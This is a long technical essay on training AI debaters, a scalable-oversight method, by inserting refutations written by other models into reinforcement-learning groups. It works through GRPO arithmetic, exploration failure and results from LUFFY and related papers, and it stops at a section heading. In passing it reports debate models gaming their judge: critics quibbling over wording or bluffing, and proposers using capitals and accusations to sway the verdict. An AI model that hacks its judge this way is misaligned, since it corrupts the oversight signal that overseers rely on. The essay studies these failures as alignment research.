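# Training AI debaters on refutations written by other models

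## Why a debater can fail to find a refutation

Debate is a method of training AI systems in which two models argue over a question before a judge, whose verdict determines each model's reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise systems on questions too hard for a person to answer or check unaided. The judge may be a human or a model, usually one weaker than the debaters. It can judge without knowing the answer, as long as it can follow the argument and recognise a decisive objection when a debater raises one.

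Debaters learn by trial and error from arguments they generate themselves, so a debater that never generates the decisive objection never receives the reward that would teach it to raise that objection. One remedy is to take the objection from another model and add it to the training data. Researchers have used similar borrowing to teach mathematical reasoning since 2025. Whether this can work in debate depends on how debaters learn and why they can go so long without generating an objection.

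### The game and the case for honesty

In the 2018 version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In some recent work, a proposer states and defends an answer, and a critic attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains debaters in this form on mathematics problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace a human's. The judge votes eight times on each debate. The proposer earns r, its share of the votes, and the critic earns 1 − r, so if six votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

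Suppose the proposer claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up. The claim looks true because the value is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it is 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41². A critic who points this out has given a refutation, which is an argument that shows the claim is false and that the judge can check. The judge can check this one by multiplying 41 by 41, even if they would never have thought of trying n = 40.

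Irving and colleagues base the whole method on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies against a perfect opponent loses, and the best strategy is to tell the truth. They also hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

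Irving and colleagues support debate with a formal analogy from complexity theory. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. On its own, H settles only the questions it can compute. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. If a critic then replies with y, the debate can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

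In the prime example, x is the proposer's claim, y is a number offered against it, and the claim fails because a single y makes H reject. The words "for every y" matter because the theorem covers every critique that anybody could write, whereas a training run contains only those the critic writes.

The experiment in the 2018 paper does not test that difference. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with randomly chosen pixels. But the programs picked each pixel by a tree search, not by a learned debating strategy. The search simulated 10,000 continuations per move and scored them with the judge itself. A search of that size can cover a good part of the possible moves when a move is one pixel in a small image, but not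 when a move is a paragraph of argument.

The same paper raises the general worry that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. Training could also cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and forgetting how to point out lies, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

### How the debaters learn

Irving and colleagues address unequal strength through self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself. The opponents are therefore evenly matched, and as one improves, the other faces a harder task. Kenton and colleagues do this with a single model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted to play either proposer or critic. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed.

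Refuting a claim can be harder than making it, even when the debaters are equally strong. Asserting that the polynomial always gives primes takes one sentence, but refuting it takes a search through values of n, the first forty of which give primes. Because the debaters are copies of the same model, they also share blind spots. A model that does not think of n = 40 as a critic is unlikely to think of it as a proposer, which may be why it made the claim.

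The learning itself works on probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and reinforcement learning calls that distribution the policy. The policy gradient is a rule for adjusting it: sample some responses, score them, and shift the model's parameters so that the better ones become likelier. A sampled response y to a prompt x contributes

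A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

to the update. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the response, and ∇ log π points in the direction in which a change of parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A(y) is the advantage, the amount by which the response scored better than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. A response that the model did not sample contributes no term at all.

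Methods differ in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes it from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits the method to Shao and colleagues (2024) and notes its use in training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model. Many earlier systems trained an additional network to predict how well a response ought to do. GRPO dispenses with it: the model writes several responses to one prompt, a rollout group, and each response i gets the advantage

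Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*COPO* (2025) describes how responses that score above the group's average become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. The full objective also multiplies each advantage by an importance ratio, which corrects for small changes in the model since it wrote the responses.

In debate, the responses in a group have to share the preceding turns as well as the question, or the comparison would be unfair. Kenton and colleagues play the debate up to a randomly chosen turn, hold that beginning fixed, sample several responses at that turn only, and continue the debate from each one to a verdict. Their learning algorithm is proprietary and may not be GRPO, but the sampling is structured the same way. For the critic, then, a group is several critiques of the same proposal.

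### The counterexample that never comes up

Suppose a judge who makes no mistakes scores a group of eight critiques of the prime claim, giving each a reward of 1 if it refutes the claim and 0 if it does not. If only one critique refutes it, by giving n = 40, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The refutation gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the other seven critiques gets about −0.38, so training strongly favors the refutation.

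If none of the eight critiques gives the refutation, all of them lose. One might complain that the proposer offered no proof, another might try n = 10, and a third might wrongly claim that 71 is divisible by 7. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The gradient is therefore also zero, and the critic learns nothing from the eight critiques, not even that they were bad. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, points out this zero gradient for groups with equal rewards.

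How often this happens depends on the probability p that a single critique contains the refutation. Suppose p is 0.0001, counting every valid counterexample, including ones such as n = 41, where all three terms are divisible by 41. A current model would probably recall a counterexample because the polynomial is famous, so this value is meant to represent claims whose refutation the model does not know. The chance that a group of eight critiques contains at least one refutation is then 1 − 0.9999⁸, or about 0.08%, so the critic learns something from only about one group in 1,250. This is an exploration failure, in which the learner fails to learn a good argument because it almost never samples it.

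| Chance that one critique refutes the claim | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

While p is small, the chance of finding the refutation grows only in proportion to group size. It takes about 6,900 critiques of this claim to have an even chance of seeing the refutation at least once, which is more than any sensible training run would sample for one question. When turns are chosen at random, as in Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates, only about half the visits to a question train the critic, so the 1,250 groups require about 2,500 visits.

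Meanwhile, the proposer earns almost as much reward for the false claim as for the true answer. The false claim loses one debate in 10,000, so its average reward is 0.9999, against 1 for a proposer who gives the true answer and cites n = 40. The difference would be 1 against a perfect critic, but here it is 0.0001, which equals the critic's chance of catching the falsehood. Comparing proposals within a group can make this worse. If six of eight proposals assert the claim and win, while two say only that they are unsure and the judge rejects them, each false assertion gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each admission of doubt about −1.73. If all eight assert the claim and win, the advantages are zero for the proposer too, and the false claim stays as likely as it was.

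This arithmetic treats p as fixed, but practice on other claims can raise it. A critic that has won elsewhere by substituting the constant term into a polynomial will try n = 41 here and find the refutation. The critic still fails where nothing it practises leads towards the missing argument. p can also fall during training. The DAPO paper reports that in early runs with GRPO and a related method, the model's responses within some groups became nearly identical as training went on, and a model that keeps writing the same critique will not find a new one.

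This problem is well known outside debate. *RePO* (2025) lists it as a limitation of GRPO on tasks that are too easy or too hard, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes the same point about samples that are too similar. DAPO discards questions on which every response succeeds or every response fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. Adding this step raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 42 to 50. The filter makes training more efficient on problems where a program checks the answers. Applied to the critic, however, it would discard 1,249 of every 1,250 groups on the prime claim, removing the claim almost entirely from the critic's training.

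When no critique in a group is a true refutation, a fallible judge may reward a bad one, which is worse than giving no training signal. Suppose one critique quibbles over the definition of "whole number" and wins one vote out of eight, while the other seven critiques win none. Its reward is only 0.125, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also an eighth of what it would be if a true refutation had won all eight votes. The quibble therefore gets the same advantage as that refutation would have, 2.65. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic picked at ambiguities in the wording of problems, which occasionally earned it a fraction of the reward.

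Evidence that debate critics suffer from exploration failure is indirect. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the critic often conceded early in training, and its reward levelled off fairly soon. To find out whether it could do better, they trained a critic on fixed solutions with the true labels available. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. A shortage of good refutations among the critic's samples would also slow improvement, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Debate can still be useful with an imperfect critic. In the same work, proposers trained with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for those trained without one, and the critic also prevented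 the later decline seen in the others.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used GRPO to train a prover in a game related to debate, where the prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. After training, the prover barely differed from the model it started as, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. They conclude that incentives that hold at equilibrium need not be learnable by gradient methods, and that scale alone does not explain the result. The general point is fair, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The main model had one billion parameters, and the prover was updated only every fifth iteration, or about twenty times in a run of 100. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters did no better, but they were also short. The results don't show whether the prover lacked good moves to learn from or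 failed to learn from those it had.

### On-policy and off-policy data

The critiques in all these groups are on-policy, meaning they are sampled from the current version of the learner (the model in training). Text from any other source, such as an older version of the learner, a different model or a person, is off-policy. The distinction is not exact in practice, because DAPO makes sixteen updates on each batch of samples, and by the last update the learner has changed slightly since it generated the batch.

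Debate training has used off-policy text before, but not to fill gaps in a rollout group. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) first trained a model to imitate transcripts of human debaters and of GPT-4. It then trained the model through self-play, using a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, rather than GRPO. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. During self-play, the rewards applied to speeches the model had written itself, so the comparison left out any argument missing from those speeches.

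A borrowed refutation is one written by a model other than the learner, called the source model. Trainers inject it so that the rewards can reinforce an argument missing from the learner's own critiques. They would place "n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41" in a group with seven critiques from the learner. If the judge accepts it, the group contains a winner every time the claim comes up, instead of once in 1,250 times. The updates should then raise the critic's own chance of producing the refutation. Once that chance reaches one in ten, more than half of all groups of eight will contain the refutation without injection. The proposer then begins to lose with the false claim, so its rewards favor dropping it. This doesn't guarantee exploration, since an argument that the source model also lacks will stay missing. Trainers would most like the critic to learn the habit behind the argument and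 start trying awkward values of n on polynomials for which nobody has supplied a counterexample.

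## Where borrowed refutations come from and where they enter the debate

A borrowed refutation helps only with claims that the learner cannot refute by itself, so a source's overall skill is a rough guide to its value. Suppose the learner refutes 70 of 100 false claims. A stronger model from the same family refutes 80, including all of the learner's 70, so it adds 10. A model from another company also refutes 70, but it adds 20 because the learner misses 20 of those. A trainer could measure the real numbers by running the learner and each possible source on a sample of claims whose answers are known.

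### Choosing a source

In mathematics, researchers usually borrow from a stronger model. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) teaches a model with ready-made solutions from stronger ones such as DeepSeek-R1. A solution to a fixed problem stays useful however often the learner attempts that problem, but a refutation goes out of date sooner because it has to fit what the proposer has just written. The refutation "n = 40 gives 1681" works against any proposal that makes the prime claim, but if the proposer writes a two-page proof with a slip in the fourth line, the stronger model has to read that proof to find the slip. The trainer may therefore have to pay for a call to the stronger model on each new proposal.

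How strong the source must be depends partly on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five model pairings and made no difference for the other two. Where debate helped, the critic could sort right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could after reading only the proposer's opening. The judge's general ability did not predict whether debate helped. Five pairings are few, and Elasky and colleagues trained no debaters, but a trainer can compare any candidate source with the judge in the same way before collecting its refutations.

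A different model of similar strength may notice different things. In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post on debates about code and logic, one participant conjectures that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge, while a critic from another family might raise different objections, and promises experiments to test this. Outside debate, *More Than One Teacher* (2025) draws on a pool of guiding models. It replaces some of the learner's failed attempts with solutions from these models only when the learner's own attempts earn too little reward, and it prefers the solutions that the learner seems best able to follow. This variety requires the trainer to run or rent several models.

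An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the learner saved during training, requires almost no extra resources and can restore arguments that the learner has since dropped. This would help if debaters forget how to point out lies, as Irving and colleagues feared. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles of forgetting by matching each saved critic and proposer against opponents saved slightly earlier or later. The critic improved over roughly the first quarter of training, after which they saw no consistent trend and no clear cycling. Some refutations may still have been lost, because win rates can stay level while a critic swaps one set of objections for another. A very early checkpoint would be a poor source, since the critic often conceded early in training, and no checkpoint can supply a refutation that the model has never been able to find.

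People can supply arguments that no available model makes. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Michael and others in which debate helped judges when skilled humans argued but not when GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 is a poor stand-in for current models. But no team of human debaters could answer fresh proposals as fast as training can require. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) generated 512 debates for every training step, at about $2.50 a step. At that rate, human refutations would have to be written in advance.

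The sources also differ in whether a trainer can obtain the probabilities they assign to the borrowed text. The importance ratio needs these because it divides the learner's probability of each token by the source's. The trainer can compute them exactly for an earlier checkpoint. The trainer can also compute them for another model with public weights, but they will not line up token by token if the two models split text into tokens differently. A commercial model may not return them, and a human writer cannot supply them. *Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective* (2025) uses the guiding model's probabilities in the ratio, so it needs a source that provides them. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* sets the source's probabilities to 1, which would let it use text from any source.

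Token probabilities can mislead even when they are known. If a trainer samples 32 critiques from a source model and keeps the one a judge likes best, the model's probability for that critique differs from the probability that sampling and selection together would produce it.

### Answering a refutation or learning to make it

A trainer can give the n = 40 refutation to the proposer as the opponent's move or place it among the critic's responses as if the critic had written it. These uses differ in where the refutation appears in the policy-gradient term A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x). In the first, the refutation is part of the prompt x. The proposer samples its own response y, so its update remains on-policy, and nothing in that update makes the critic more likely to write the refutation. In the second, the refutation is the response y, and training updates the critic off-policy according to how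 well the refutation scored.

Some related methods use other models' text only as input. In *MADA-RL* (2026), several generators answer a question, and a critic reads their answers before giving its own. The critic is rewarded for beating the generators, and the correctness part of its advantage is twice the difference between its own score and their average accuracy. If a quarter of the generators are right, a correct critic gets +1.5 and an incorrect one gets −0.5. The critic therefore gains most from a correct answer when the generators are wrong, but its update reinforces only answers it wrote itself.

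*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from a weaker model to train a stronger one. The strong model answers a question, and the weak model criticises the answer. The method then computes the strong model's token probabilities for that answer twice, once with the critique in its context and once without. Training moves the probabilities without the critique towards those with it, so the strong model learns to answer as if it had read the critique. The weak model is not trained, but it writes new critiques before each pass through the data because the strong model's errors change.

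A debate trainer might also use refutations from another model. Kenton and colleagues say in their post on the Google DeepMind work that they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. The critic makes the training reward more accurate, which a good enough outside critic could also do. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling up to 20 proposals on each of ten programming questions and selecting the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, selecting from more proposals raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting among the critic's attempts as well brought only small gains that were not statistically significant. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which an untrained critic may outperform a trained one, though they had not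 yet run that comparison themselves.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, training with a frozen critic did no better than training without one. They also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together are such a source, so a proposer could learn which false claims the critic misses. A critic that learns can adapt as the proposer changes, and once it has learned a refutation, the trainer no longer needs another model to write it.

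### One training step, turn by turn

Kenton and colleagues' sampling method, prefix-then-diverge, shows where each use would fit. Here is one step in a debate with a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal, with eight responses at the chosen turn as in the earlier example.

1. The program picks one of the three turns at random. Suppose it picks the critique.
2. The current model writes the proposal once, here the prime claim. This text stays fixed.
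3. The same model, now prompted as critic, writes eight independent critiques of that proposal.
4. For each critique, the model writes one rebuttal, and the judge votes on each finished debate.
5. The program computes the gradient from the eight critiques alone. The rebuttals affected the verdicts but receive no update at this step.

Kenton and colleagues sample every turn from the current policy. A trainer who wanted to borrow refutations from another model would replace one or more of those samples, and the effect would depend on which turns they replaced.

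| Turn picked for training | Place of the borrowed critique | Text that receives a gradient | Critiques needed from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | After each of the eight proposals | The proposals | 8 |
| Critique | Beside seven critiques by the learner | The critiques, including the borrowed one | 1 |
| Rebuttal | Before the eight rebuttals | The rebuttals | 1 |

Only the middle row trains the critic on the refutation. The source should write the refutation after the program has set the proposal, since a critique of a different proposal may miss the mistake in this one. The first row takes more work because eight proposals may contain eight different errors. It also gives the proposer the clearest training signal against the prime claim, because proposals containing the claim lose and proposals without it can win.

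The option in the last row is less attractive because, once the false claim and a sound refutation are both fixed, the proposer can no longer win honestly, and the most rewarded rebuttals are those that persuade the judge to dismiss a correct objection. In Kenton and colleagues' three-turn debates with a weakened judge, the proposer's rebuttals began to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Many of the critic's points were bluffs, so the proposer was resisting unsound refutations as well as sound ones. Still, a trainer who borrows strong refutations might do better to skip rebuttal training whenever the proposal is known to be false.

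Training the critic on a borrowed refutation is also a problem because the refutation may come without its hidden reasoning. Both of Kenton and colleagues' debaters reason privately before they write the text that the opponent and judge read, and a response without a properly formatted reasoning section earns −1 instead of its reward. A refutation written by a person has no such section, and a commercial model may withhold its own. The proposer can answer a refutation without seeing the reasoning behind it, but the critic would learn to write "n = 40" without first writing out the search that leads to 40.

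Wells and colleagues run eight complete debates on each question and compare the eight critiques with one another, although each critique responds to a different proposal. A borrowed critique could score above the group's average simply because the proposal it responded to was wrong. Prefix-then-diverge sampling is the better setting for testing borrowed critiques because it keeps the proposal fixed.

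### What earlier debate training borrowed

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters on their own arguments. The debaters started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 and argued about a story that the judge could not see. The reward for each argument was the judge's logit for the answer it supported minus the logit for the other answer, where logits are the judge's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. If the judge gave answer A an 88% chance, the argument for A would get a reward of about +2 and the argument for B about −2. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older policy-gradient method, then updated the debater on both arguments. In one experiment, the judge was trained alongside the debater, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

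These debates could not include a borrowed refutation like the one in the prime example, because each debater made one opening statement without seeing the other's. Debaters could at most anticipate obvious objections. Radhakrishnan chose this format because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds.

Arnesen and colleagues began by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, adapted to read long stories, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Of these, 564 came from 97 debates between people. The other 2,010 (78%) came from 335 debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, with each speech chosen as the best of 32 attempts. They mixed in 1,716 general instructions to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Imitation treats every speech as the learner's own action and makes its words more probable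 whether or not the speech would persuade the judge, so a weak objection from GPT-4 Turbo counts as much as a decisive one.

The next stage was preference training on the model's own speeches. Whenever the debater being trained had to speak, the program sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. Over two turns, this produced four complete debates and three pairs of speeches to compare. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in its side across the debates that contained it. Each of two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. If one speech in a pair had come from GPT-4 Turbo, the judge's verdict would have determined whether training reinforced it.

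After the model was trained to imitate outside speeches, its win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67% during preference training. But refutation seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read speeches for both sides by models that had never seen each other's arguments. It was equally accurate in one-turn debates, where neither side could reply, and two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge failed to use their refutations.

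Direct tests in debate therefore cover imitation before training and outside critics as opponents. No published experiment appears to have placed another model's refutation among a debate critic's own responses and used the judge's verdict to determine its gradient. The closest work may be *ThinkTuning* (2025), which trains a student model to solve problems rather than to refute an opponent. A teacher model writes feedback on some of the student's attempts, the trainer adds the feedback to those attempts, and GRPO compares them with the unaided ones in a single group. Attempts that reach the right answer with the teacher's help tend to get a higher advantage.

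## Mixing borrowed and self-generated arguments in one update

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes LUFFY, a method that several later papers on mathematical reasoning build on. Unlike ThinkTuning, LUFFY puts a complete solution written by another model into the rollout group.

### How LUFFY builds a group

For one problem, a training step runs as follows.

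1. The learner writes seven solutions.
2. The program adds one solution that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before training began.
3. A checker compares each of the eight final answers with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. R1's solution always earns 1, because Yan and colleagues kept only solutions that had already passed such a check.
4. The program subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each reward to get the advantages.
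5. The program updates the learner with these advantages.

Step 4 leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. LUFFY takes this omission from Dr. GRPO, a variant whose developers argue that the division biases training.

The update follows the gradient of one objective with two sums:

J = (1/Z) · [ Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ · Aᵢ + Σₜ wₜ · A_b ]

The first sum covers every token t of the learner's seven solutions i, and the second covers every token of the borrowed solution b. The importance ratio rᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current learner divided by its probability under the learner when it wrote the solution. At the first update after sampling, this ratio equals 1 and the first sum reduces to the ordinary policy gradient. The factor wₜ weights the borrowed tokens, and LUFFY sets it so that tokens to which the learner assigns low probability still have a strong effect. Z is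 a normalising constant.

The advantages Aᵢ and A_b both use the mean of all eight rewards, which connects the two sums. How strongly the learner imitates R1 on a problem therefore depends on how well its own seven solutions did.

### The same group in a debate

In the prime example, suppose the trainer adds the n = 40 refutation to seven critiques written by the critic, and an error-free judge scores each of the eight 1 or 0. If only the borrowed refutation wins, the mean reward is 1/8, so the borrowed refutation gets an advantage of +7/8 and each of the critic's own critiques gets −1/8.

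If five of the critic's seven attempts also win, the mean rises to 6/8. Each winner, including the borrowed refutation, gets +1/4, and the two losers get −3/4 each. In general, if k of the seven win, the borrowed refutation gets (7 − k)/8 and each losing critique gets −(k + 1)/8.

| Critic's own wins, out of 7 | Advantage of the borrowed refutation | Advantage of each losing critique | Borrowed share of all positive advantage |
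|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7/8 | −1/8 | 100% |
| 1 | +3/4 | −1/4 | 50% |
| 3 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 25% |
| 5 | +1/4 | −3/4 | 17% |
| 7 | 0 | (none lose) | (none) |

Imitation fades as the critic improves, so the trainer doesn't have to set a schedule for reducing it. The borrowed refutation's advantage shrinks, and more of the critic's own attempts win and share the positive part of the update with it. If each of the critic's attempts wins with probability p, the borrowed refutation's average advantage is 7(1 − p)/8, which is 0.79 when p is 0.1, 0.44 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9.

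A borrowed refutation hardly changes the update for a critic that already does well. If five of the critic's own seven critiques win, the winners have an advantage of about +0.29 and the losers about −0.71. Adding the borrowed refutation changes these to +0.25 and −0.75.

The fading depends only on rewards, so it doesn't matter which argument the critic wins with. A critic that wins with n = 41 reduces the pull towards n = 40 as much as one that has copied n = 40, which a trainer would want. But a critic that wins by misleading the judge also reduces the pull, possibly before it has learned any refutation.

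Yan and colleagues report a pattern of this kind in LUFFY's training. Early on, the learner's solutions grew towards the length of R1's, and its rewards dipped. Later, its own solutions had more influence on the updates, and its rewards overtook those of on-policy training. The effect of the imitation persisted, however. On 1,000 held-out problems, they measured the overlap in wording between each trained model's solutions and R1's with BLEU, a score that runs from 0 to 100. LUFFY scored 44.8, compared with 8.8 for on-policy training and 57.5 for a model that had only imitated R1.

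The mathematics problems stay the same throughout training, but in debate, a proposer that keeps losing with the prime claim will move on to other claims. If the critic can't refute the new ones, k returns to 0 and the borrowed text regains its full influence. Imitation might then fade on each claim but not over the whole run.

Every problem in LUFFY's training set has a correct solution, but a true proposal has no refutation. If the judge is sound, all eight critiques of a true proposal lose and the group has no effect on the update, even though the trainer has paid for the source model's critique.

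Finally, a borrowed critique can lose while others win, which never happens to LUFFY's verified solutions. If two of the critic's attempts win and the borrowed one fails, the borrowed one gets −1/4, and the update makes the critic less likely to write it. The update should do this to a bad critique, but not to a sound refutation that the judge couldn't follow. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related method for mathematics that avoids this kind of negative update. In each group of sixteen solutions, the learner writes fifteen alone and one with help from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. That model replaces some of the learner's tokens as the learner writes. If the assisted solution is wrong, the method leaves it out of the update.

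The same method stops giving assistance after 60 training steps to avoid restricting the learner's exploration. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, instead decide whether to give help separately for each group of eight answers. The learner answers a question seven times, and a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. If any answer meets all the criteria, the learner makes an eighth attempt in the usual way. Otherwise, it is shown the criteria its best answer failed and revises that answer, and the revision joins the group as off-policy text.

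A debate trainer could adopt this rule and ask the source model for a refutation only when all seven of the critic's attempts have lost. That happens in 48% of groups when p is 0.1 and in fewer than 1% when p is 0.5. The saving would be larger than in mathematics, because debate may need a new refutation for every new proposal. True proposals would still trigger calls to the source model, since every critique of them ought to lose.

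### LUFFY's results

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics. The training set held about 46,000 problems, each with a verified R1 solution of at most 8,192 tokens, and training ran for 500 steps. They tested the trained model on six mathematics benchmarks, and on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks to see whether the gains carried over. The table gives average scores in per cent. Supervised fine-tuning means training the model to reproduce R1's solutions token by token.

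| Training method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus an imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

In mathematics, LUFFY beat on-policy training by 4.6 points. The gain was largest on OlympiadBench (57.2 against 46.8) and the 2025 AIME competition (23.1 against 15.3), but LUFFY did slightly worse on the Minerva benchmark (37.5 against 39.3).

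Outside mathematics, Yan and colleagues claim in their abstract that LUFFY has an advantage of more than 6.2 points over OpenReasoner-Zero, an earlier model by another group. Its advantage over their own on-policy run is half a point. LUFFY scored higher than that run on MMLU-Pro but lower on the other two benchmarks. A longer LUFFY run of 860 steps reached 61.8, but there was no on-policy run of the same length to compare it with. Unlike the fine-tuned models in the table, LUFFY seems to have suffered little harm outside mathematics from the borrowed solutions, but there is not much sign that they helped.

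The run with an imitation loss is relevant to whether imitation needs to fade. It applied reinforcement learning to the learner's seven solutions and ordinary imitation to R1's, so the learner was still trained to imitate R1 even when all seven of its own solutions were correct. It scored below plain on-policy training, and the learner's answers grew even longer than R1's. LUFFY also weights R1's tokens differently, so the shared mean may not explain all of the ten-point difference.

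The shared mean was not enough either. When Yan and colleagues put R1's solution into the group but kept more conventional weights, the average was 44.4, a point below on-policy training. Reweighting the borrowed tokens raised it to 47.8. Removing the clip, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, raised it to 50.1. The same two changes did not help on-policy training. A debate trainer who added refutations to the critic's groups without these changes might therefore see no benefit, even if every refutation were sound.

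The result closest to the prime claim comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that is much weaker at mathematics. Yan and colleagues made an easy set of 7,300 problems that R1 had solved within 2,000 tokens and a hard set of 25,400 that it had solved within 4,000. On-policy training worked on the easy set, but its rewards collapsed to zero on the hard set, as one would expect if almost every group contained only failed attempts. LUFFY's rewards rose steadily on both sets. The trained model was still poor, and after LUFFY training on the easy set it averaged 13.2 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 9.6 for on-policy training and 17.1 for Meta's instruction-following version of Llama.

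Yan and colleagues note that they tested only models of up to about eight billion parameters, with one borrowed solution per problem, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Debate is designed for tasks whose answers a program can't check.

### Unstable training

Bi and colleagues used LUFFY as a baseline in a study covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and general reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on about 10,000 questions, with seven answers from the learner and one from OpenAI's o3 in each group. LUFFY improved the models less than on-policy training did. The models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, also rose sharply during training. Bi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between o3's answers and the learner's own. Their preferred method, in which the learner revises its own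 answer, stayed stable and scored higher. That result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the method also used more detailed rewards.

The learner's own solutions can be a second cause of instability. *MOER* (2026) found that LUFFY collapsed midway through training when each batch of solutions was used for four updates. By the later updates, the learner differed so much from the version that wrote the solutions that some of the ratios rᵢₜ became very large, and LUFFY had removed the clip that would have limited them. *MOER* restores a clip for the learner's own tokens, and its training stayed stable in the same setting. This problem could matter more in debate than in mathematics, because a debate reward requires a finished exchange and several votes from a judge, which gives trainers a stronger reason to reuse each batch.

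*RePO* attributes LUFFY's instability on hard problems to converting another model's text into the learner's token vocabulary. This criticism looks weaker than the others, because LUFFY never uses R1's token probabilities and so has no need to match one model's tokens to the other's. *RePO* and *MOER* both present rival methods, so there was little reason to tune LUFFY carefully in either paper.

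### Fine-tuning first

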